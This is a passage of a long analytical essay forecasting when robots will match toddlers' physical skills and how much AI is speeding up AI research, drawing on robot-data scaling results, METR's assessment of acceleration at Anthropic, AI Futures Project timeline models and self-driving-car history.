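Zheng and colleagues fit the error *L* to the amount of data *D* as *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*). They give *D* in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, so the formula only makes sense with *D* in thousands of hours. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by about 0.007. The formula would give zero error at around three million hours, which is impossible for a real predictor, so the curve has to flatten before then.

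Xiaomi's results give a rough estimate of how much data reliable robots need. In places they had never seen, its robots failed 47% of the time after 2,500 hours of pretraining data, 31% after 10,000 and 25% after 20,000. Those three points fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If that trend held, 90% success would take about 400,000 hours, less than Generalist already has, while 99% would take about 800 million. Three points are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation. Still, a robot that only has to match two-year-olds may need a tiny fraction of the data needed for one reliable enough to sell.

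But the four tasks behind those figures were all in the training data, so the estimate does not cover learning new tasks. In simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model completed 57% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on and 32% of those it had not.

Better methods can also matter more than data. With about one hour of robot data per task, GEN-0 averaged a 64% success rate on a group of tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, and Generalist reports 99% for GEN-1. The company roughly doubled its data between the two models. With an exponent of 0.3, that would have cut the failure rate from 36% to about 29%, but it fell to 1%. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, and Generalist credits better training methods, more computing power and learning from the robot's own attempts. A forecast based on data alone would have been much too slow for these tasks, though Generalist chose which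 tasks to show and says that others it tried did not reach 99%.

### Which data, and which error?

How much an hour of training data helps a robot depends on how varied the data is. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that robots coped better with new places and objects as the number of places and objects in training rose, roughly following a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same places with the same objects showed no such pattern. Under the fitted law, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on one task, arranging a computer mouse, would take 1,191 different pairings of place and object.

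Adding data can even make robots perform worse. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found in blind tests that simply mixing recordings from different robots often reduced performance. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that failure rates fell as a power law with more demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations needed grew exponentially as tasks required finer control.

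Most scaling laws describe prediction error, which is easy to measure, but the toddler milestone requires success on real tasks. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of model to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their prediction errors with their success rates over 930 attempts by a real robot arm. Within each kind, models trained on more demonstrations had lower error and succeeded more often. But the model with the lowest error overall succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

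In 96% of that model's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The prediction test couldn't reveal this, because the person in the recordings always moved. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of the training recordings, the success rate rose from 5% to 49% without any new data.

This was a small experiment, with one task and at most 200 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues found that error tracked real performance closely when only the amount of data changed. A falling error curve is therefore decent evidence that one company's method is improving, but it can't show which company is ahead or how close any company's robots are to a toddler's physical skills.

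### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) made the best-known case that robots have far too little data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, explained the figure in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). One person would need 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours of nonstop reading, to read all the text that developers use to train large language models.

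The comparison assumes that an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of reading, and that robots need at least as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, because physical work is more complex. The comparison also assumes there is no faster way to get the data. Goldberg doubts that video can supply it, because video doesn't give the exact motions of the hands, and says simulation hasn't worked for dexterity. That leaves teleoperation, where eight hours of work yield eight hours of data.

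Zheng and colleagues' results count against the point about video, since estimated hand positions were accurate enough to more than double their robot's score. Goldberg maintained his argument after Generalist announced its 270,000 hours. In a January interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he described a massive shortage of high-quality data from real physical interaction.

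Others think language models are the wrong comparison. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, from the investment firm Wing VC, quotes the roboticist Sergey Levine, who compares robot data with the data for models that handle both images and text, and estimates the gap at a factor of 10 to 100. Wing VC translates this into about one million hours. Robots may also be able to get much of what they need from the internet. *ScaleVLA* (2026) attached a robot controller to image-and-text models of different sizes, the largest with 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The bigger models helped most where robot data was scarce.

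Robots can also collect data in parallel. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long robots would take to match the two trillion tokens, or pieces of text, used to train Meta's language model Llama 2, counting each second of robot recording as ten tokens. If only about a tenth of the recording is useful, one robot would need roughly 70,000 years, so a fleet of 70,000 could collect enough in about a year.

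Goldberg himself proposes a similar solution, which is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then let them gather data as they work. Waymo's robotaxis and Ambi's parcel sorters already do this. But working robots mostly repeat what they can already do. A million hours of sorting parcels in the same few warehouses would provide too little of the variety that helps robots cope with new places.

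How far apart these positions put the date depends on how fast data collection grows. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would reach one million hours around spring 2027 but would need about 1,700 years to reach 877 million. If its rate of collection doubled every year from late 2025, it would reach 877 million in about 2036, and a nearly 900-fold disagreement about the data needed would shift the date by only about ten years. Goldberg said in September 2025 that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years, but both jobs demand much more than a toddler's physical skills.

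### A child's 8,800 hours

A child who is awake twelve hours a day has been awake for about 8,800 hours by the age of two. Generalist's half a million hours is 57 times as much, and even the 20,000 hours Wu and colleagues used is more than twice as much. Robots still lack a toddler's physical skills, so hours of experience can't be all that matters.

The comparison overstates how efficiently the child learns, because evolution had already prepared the child's brain for this kind of learning. A toddler also acts with one body, feels what happens, and can immediately try again with a different grip, while a robot model in pretraining mostly trains on recordings of other bodies and can't test what would have happened if the hand had closed sooner. Still, the child shows that a learner can reach this level with a few thousand hours of its own experience, so not every possible learner needs Goldberg's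 877 million hours.

Robots have become much quicker at learning a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports the success rates behind the August 2026 claim of learning from one demonstration. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or unzipping a pouch, the model averaged 59% success after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it averaged 83%.

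The 59% looks similar to the half of infants who copied the forehead trick, but the robot usually had more help. Its demonstrations generally included the exact movements, recorded by handheld grippers or by the robot itself, although in some cases it could copy a person's bare hands. The recording also stayed in the model's 30-second memory while it worked, whereas the infants had only watched and then had to wait before copying the trick. GEN-1.5 had also been in pretraining for more than eight months, so although it needs little data for each new task, it needed an enormous amount beforehand.

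The possibility of more efficient learning adds some probability to early dates. If someone finds a way for robots to learn even a tenth as efficiently as a child, existing recordings would be more than enough data, and forecasters would see little sign of the advance beforehand in curves based on today's methods.

### Does dexterity need touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, so more of it won't help. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

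Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because it built on decades of engineering rather than starting from raw signals. Engineers had already learned to record and transmit sound and pictures in forms that preserve what people need to hear and see. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch and play it back. He therefore considers it a fantasy that humanoids will match human workers' hands within decades, and expects even the first profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

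Results since then count against the strong form of this claim. Brooks pointed to Holson's fifteen chores as things humanoids couldn't do, and Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed most of them, judging pressure by camera. Zheng and colleagues built a robot with five-fingered hands, and the inputs they describe are three cameras and the robot's joint positions, with no touch readings. It learned to separate one card from a deck, unscrew bottle caps, and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. Given one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, it folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed bottles with 55%.

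The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the woman in it had learned to use her hands with touch and then suddenly lost it, while a robot can learn from the start to rely on sight. A reader raised a related objection with Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is still very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody who lacks touch can pick the right object out of a bag without looking.

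That reply is convincing about factory workers, but it matters less for toddlers because the toddler rule mostly involves objects in plain view. A bigger problem is that the rule allows a robot only twice the children's time, and the woman with numb fingertips took about four times as long as usual. If Brooks is right, useful humanoid workers won't arrive before the late 2030s, but a robot that learned to work quickly by sight could still match a toddler years earlier.

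### Heat, wear and falls

More data won't stop a robot's motors from overheating. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs a 10-minute rest, according to Understanding AI. The problem is shrinking, since a year or two earlier the G1 could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most and then had to cool for half an hour or more. But at 15 minutes on and 10 off, a robot doing trials back to back would still take 1.7 times as long as one that ran continuously. That would use up most of the toddler rule's time allowance, even if the robot moved as fast as a child.

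Wear can take a long time to show. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids fell over whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed with use until crouching disconnected a cable. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, which a toddler at play takes in a couple of hours. Hands wear out too. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why most robots still use a simple two-fingered gripper.

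Falling is the main danger humanoid robots pose to people. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers. The company 1X has designed a lighter, softer humanoid for homes but is excluding families with young children from its testing programme.

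A toddler-sized robot would avoid much of this danger, and the toddler rule allows one. A wheeled base would be safer still, because it stays upright when it loses power, but most wheeled robots would fail on the stairs. A wheeled robot could therefore match toddlers at handling objects long before any robot passes the whole test. Understanding AI expects companies to make legged robots safe eventually, but warns that faster progress in AI won't necessarily speed up that engineering.

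## How much could AI speed up the research that both forecasts depend on?

A straight extrapolation assumes that research will continue at its recent pace. If AI does a growing part of AI research, the pace will increase, because each better model helps people build the next one sooner. The extrapolation then dates the milestone too late, and the error is much larger for distant milestones. Suppose the pace of progress starts at its historical level and doubles every year. A milestone that needs one year of progress at the historical pace arrives about three months early, and one that needs ten years arrives about seven years early.

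Recent trends already include some of the speedup from AI. AI was helping with research while METR measured its 3.6-month doubling time, so halving that figure to account for AI's help would count some of that help twice. The forecast dates should move only if AI speeds up research further.

### When AI speeds up part of the work

Let *f* be the share of research time that AI affects, and *s* the number of times faster AI makes that share. If nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

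1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does 60 days of a 100-day project ten times as fast, then *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 10. Those 60 days shrink to 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5. If AI instead did 90 of the 100 days' work ten times as fast, the project would be about 5.3 times as fast. The time people still spend working or waiting therefore matters more than how fast AI does the rest.

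The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If analysis took almost no time, they might analyse each experiment more thoroughly and run fewer of them, which would save more time than the formula predicts. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for easy improvements running out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the overall speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, working the equivalent of two or three full-time jobs, was inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

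METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range, which runs from a modest change to an extraordinary one, is a judgement rather than a calculated confidence interval.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

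The estimate also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in experimental computing power is a likely driver. If so, part of the acceleration came from buying more chips, and that part may not reinforce itself as gains from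 better AI researchers would.

Progress since October 2025 could also look unusually fast partly because METR's baseline includes a slower period. The baseline begins in March 2024, before the availability of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that these models improve about two to three times as fast as other models.

Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details of the bottlenecks are redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.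 *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes its judgement more credible than Anthropic's own, but outsiders still can't check it.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

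1. AI capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. They must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share in it.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the computing power unchanged, tripling output takes nine times the labour. A range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes a range of 4 to 9.
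3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten.

Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about twelve. The match is weak support, because such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's second step also depends heavily on how much experiments matter relative to labour, which nobody has measured well. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, tripling output would take 27 times the labour, which would cast doubt on the claim that AI caused the acceleration.

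### Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

A few weeks before METR published, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then seemed to contradict this. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

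Both statements could be true. If AI makes a fifth of the work ten times as fast, the formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1.2, which Google might reasonably not count as significant. An executive could still honestly call that help a major factor. The number of releases is weak evidence anyway, because a company can release four versions of a model in quick succession without being able to build the next generation any sooner.

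Google's formal report should carry more weight than the interview, and it is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry. But the forecast date is when the first company reaches the milestone, so if Anthropic really has doubled its pace, the date depends more on Anthropic than on the industry average.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built the best-known model of this feedback. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gain from better methods. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at writing code and choosing experiments. That speeds up the search for better methods, which raises effective compute again.

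The model dates several milestones:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human research team without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

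*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains the Automated Coder forecast with a simpler version that has three parameters. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of one means no help. The simpler version extrapolates uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

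The starting value of 2 is uncertain. Anthropic's staff survey gave a typical coding uplift of 4, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but warned that people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the simple forecast a year later, to about May 2029.

The authors then weigh results from the full model, using time horizons, uplift and company revenue as alternative ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Their August forecasts for that milestone assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

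| Forecaster | 10% probability by | Median | 90% probability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who use the same model and mostly the same evidence differ by 40 years on the last date. The model makes their assumptions explicit, but they still have to choose them.

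METR's assessment changed the forecasts within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The authors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

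| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
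| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from discarding every run of the model that failed to match METR's estimate, which left only runs that had been unlikely. METR's estimate was so unlikely under the model that the model may be wrong, in which case its unlikely runs are not a reliable guide either. The paper acknowledges this and lists possible errors, but reaches no strong conclusions. The other methods are simpler, but most rely on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent estimates would be.

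### Criticisms of the earlier model

The model behind *AI 2027* drew heavy criticism for giving a large probability to growth in which each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5/0.1). The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or ten hours. Critics objected that such a curve largely determines the answer in advance, and that past data could not show it was the right curve.

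One of the authors accepted some of the points and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed about method. The replacement model, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. Lifland and colleagues now say the time-horizon approach has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They therefore added approaches based on uplift and revenue, and find it somewhat encouraging that all three lead to similar dates.

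Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. Critics replied that this estimate relied on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had implied for that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that AI companies' revenue, which reflects real use, has since overtaken the prediction. After METR's assessment, they put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Whether the scenario looks too fast or too slow has depended on the measure used. The AI-driven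 speed-up, which is the measure closest to the feedback loop, has changed the most in a year.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

Before any of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2025 pilot study that asked 18 people how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. Eight of the participants were experts in AI or AI forecasting, and ten were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

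The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%, so much of the disagreement had apparently been about whether AI would reach that level. Neither group expected to learn much from seeing AI beat people at day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

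The 8% forecast for a threefold acceleration looks low, because METR's estimate for Anthropic already puts that acceleration at the edge of what METR considers plausible, more than two years before the deadline. But the estimate does not show that the forecasters were wrong, since its central figure is a doubling, it covers one company for one year, and it measures an index rather than effective compute. The medians are only a rough guide to opinion at the time, because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

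### Why robots and laboratories should gain less

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up because it happens almost entirely on computers. Tadepalli objects that the AI Futures forecasts treat the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman work in every field as a continuation of the same kind of progress. METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and progress in other fields may have to wait for data that nobody has collected yet. This objection applies directly to the scientist rule, which includes chemistry, cell biology and ecology.

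Suppose a biologist spends two weeks planning and analysing an experiment and six weeks waiting for cultures to grow. If AI makes the planning and analysis ten times as fast, the experiment takes 6.2 weeks instead of eight, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. An ecologist who has to wait for spring gains even less. AI could save more time by choosing experiments so well that the biologist needs two rounds instead of four, but current models are still weak at that kind of research judgement.

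Robotics has the same problem. Suppose a team developing a robot hand spends 30% of its time on programming and analysis and the rest on building parts and running trials. If AI made the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.4 times as fast. If the toddler milestone were ten years away at today's pace, that speedup would bring it forward by about three years, while doubling the overall pace would bring it forward by five. Faster programming also does little for worn joints and overheating motors, because testing whether a hand survives a month of use takes a month.

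Simulation can shorten the wait by replacing some physical trials with computation. If the same team could move 50 of its 70 days of physical work into a simulator, and AI made that work ten times as fast too, the overall speed-up would rise to 3.6. Because simulation works far better for walking than for handling objects, AI-driven research may improve robots' walking sooner than their ability to handle objects, unless it also produces better simulators.

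Automated laboratories help most when scientists can plan many experiments in advance. A laboratory with enough equipment can test a hundred conditions on six-week cultures in six weeks. But if each result determines the next experiment, six rounds take 36 weeks no matter how many machines the laboratory has. Similarly, a fleet of robots can run many planned trials at once, but adding robots doesn't speed up a series of trials in which each depends on the last.

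Robots can still benefit indirectly from faster AI research. General-purpose language models now outrank specialised systems on Playground's robot tests, so a better language model can improve a robot without new physical trials. A learning method that needed far less robot data than today's methods would help even more. AI researchers could develop much of it on existing recordings, though they would need a real robot to test whether it worked.

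## What do comparable cases suggest about how long it takes?

Forecasters can also set aside how AI works and ask how long similar projects have taken. They choose a group of comparable past cases, called a reference class, and find its base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in those cases. Then they adjust for how the new case differs. This helps correct for planners' tendency to imagine a project going well, because past cases include unforeseen delays.

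The answer depends heavily on which class of cases the forecaster chooses, and even on which stage of an old case they match to the new one. Understanding AI quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who wrote that robot learning for handling objects now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. Five years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. On the same schedule, a robot that works unaided in a limited set of homes would arrive in about 2031. But a sceptic could use two dates from Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* to match today's robots to an earlier stage of self-driving.

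| Stage of self-driving that today's robots resemble | Years until Waymo's 2020 service | Implied date for robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1987: a researcher shows a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich | 33 | 2059 |
| 2007: a US government contest persuades people that such cars could be practical | 13 | 2039 |
| 2015: dozens of startups are giving impressive demonstrations | 5 | 2031 |

All three rows come from the history of one technology, yet the earliest and latest dates are 28 years apart. The 1987 row is hard to defend now that Figure's robot has done chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. Choosing between the other two requires a judgement about how far robots have come, which the comparison was supposed to help us make.

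### Self-driving cars since 2015

The self-driving car industry's forecasts were far too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said in a talk that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years.

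By the end of 2021, the Phoenix suburbs were the only place in the US where anyone could hail a driverless car. In San Francisco, Waymo still put safety drivers in the cars that carried passengers. Lyft had sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary. Ford was not selling any cars without steering wheels, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they had backed.

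Waymo has grown quickly since then. It more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million, and was operating in 15 US cities by late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It opened the service to everyone in three of those cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, only on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

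Self-driving ability missed its forecast date by much less than deployment did. Waymo's public driverless rides began about a year after Urmson's late-2019 deadline, although only in one sunny area that the company had mapped. Three years after Zimmer's 2021 deadline, robotaxis provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

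Robotaxis have spread slowly partly for reasons unrelated to driving ability. Companies need permission to operate, and they have to buy and maintain thousands of cars. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, also wants robotaxis to spread more slowly and deliberately than AI has, to avoid a backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*). Delays like these would not postpone the toddler milestone, which a single robot could reach.

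But deployment also exposes weaknesses in the ability itself. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and it resumed at the end of July. Remote staff still help the cars, for example by telling one to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 4.9 stops for such help per 1,000 miles in California. The average ride there is 4.25 miles, so roughly one ride in 50 would include a stop.

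Cars are an imperfect guide to toddler-level robots. A driverless car has to be extremely safe, while under the toddler rule a robot only has to match a two-year-old's success rate, which could make its task quicker. But the robot also has to work in homes its developer has never entered, whereas Waymo chooses its cities and prepares for them, and this could make the robot's task slower. Eleven years after 2015, no company offers a car that can drive unsupervised in any city without preparation. If that is the right equivalent, even the 2031 row would require more than five years.

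### Brooks's ten-year rule

In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks writes that after a laboratory first demonstrates a task, the technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability takes another ten years, so 99.99% would take about twenty. Graduate students will do everything they can to get a robot through a demonstration, but customers don't have that help. Engineers therefore need years to find out where a method fails and build protections into the product.

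Map-making by robots fits the rule. A 1986 paper by Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman made the idea roughly practical, and hundreds of people then spent 20 years improving it. But Brooks recalls that making maps from camera images was still not really practical early this century. Roboticists have underestimated such delays before. One who joined MIT's AI laboratory in the early 1980s admits in Nautilus to telling friends that robots would be everywhere within three to five years.

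The clearest counterexamples come from warehouses. Kiva Systems was founded in 2003, and within a few years its robots were carrying shelves for the retailer Staples. In 2017, researchers at UC Berkeley published Dex-Net 2.0, a method for learning to grasp objects. By 2021, Ambi Robotics, which several of them co-founded, was sorting parcels commercially. These companies moved quickly by limiting what their robots had to do, and so did Galbot. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Staff had to train it for five minutes on every new product.

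Brooks's ten years end with a cheap product that works 99.9% of the time. The toddler rule requires neither the low price nor the reliability, so a robot could pass with most of the ten years remaining. It is harder to say when the ten years start. In a mid-2026 review of his own predictions, Brooks wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow pathways. Figure's test in 30 rented homes a couple of months later partly answered that objection, but its three chores did not test the robot on stairs.

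Brooks has a good record in that review. In 2018, for example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo serves 15 cities and lists 15 more as next, so he is almost certainly right. But a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year counts as correct however late it happens, so his record shows that he is seldom too optimistic but doesn't show that his dates are close.

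### Milestones that came early

Other reference classes point the opposite way, because AI has reached some milestones years before most people expected.

| Milestone | Earlier expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a top professional at Go | In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, guessed about ten years | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | Many biologists thought it was decades away | In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the test proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods |
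| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | In early 2022 Paul Christiano put the chance by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16% | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025 |

All three had clear scores and plenty of material to practise on. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times, and a program could determine the winner of each game immediately. Olympiad problems are short, and examiners can agree on whether a solution is right. Working out one protein structure in a laboratory can take months or years, but biologists had already published about 170,000 structures, so DeepMind could train on the results of decades of experiments. Organisers also ran a blind test of predictions every two years, using structures that had not yet been published.

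In a scientist's job, solving stated problems resembles these cases, but choosing research directions doesn't. The toddler milestone also resembles them only in part. Walking is like Go because robots can practise it in simulation. Handling objects is just as easy to score but harder to practise that way. Companies' huge collections of recorded movement might provide the training data for handling objects, as published structures did for predicting proteins. The analogy is loose, though, because a protein's structure is the exact answer the program has to predict, while a recording shows only one way of doing a chore in one home.

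Milestones can take decades to reach even when trials are cheap to run. Researchers wrote Go programs from the late 1960s and worked on predicting protein structure from the early 1970s, so both took nearly fifty years. The speed of progress in the last few of those years surprised people. People also remember Go for arriving early and self-driving cars for arriving late, so someone who wants to argue for either speed can easily put together a list of examples.

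### A starting point that assumes very little

When no single reference class fits well, a forecaster can combine several weak ones. Davidson (2021) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and then learned only how much research people were doing and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by a particular year.

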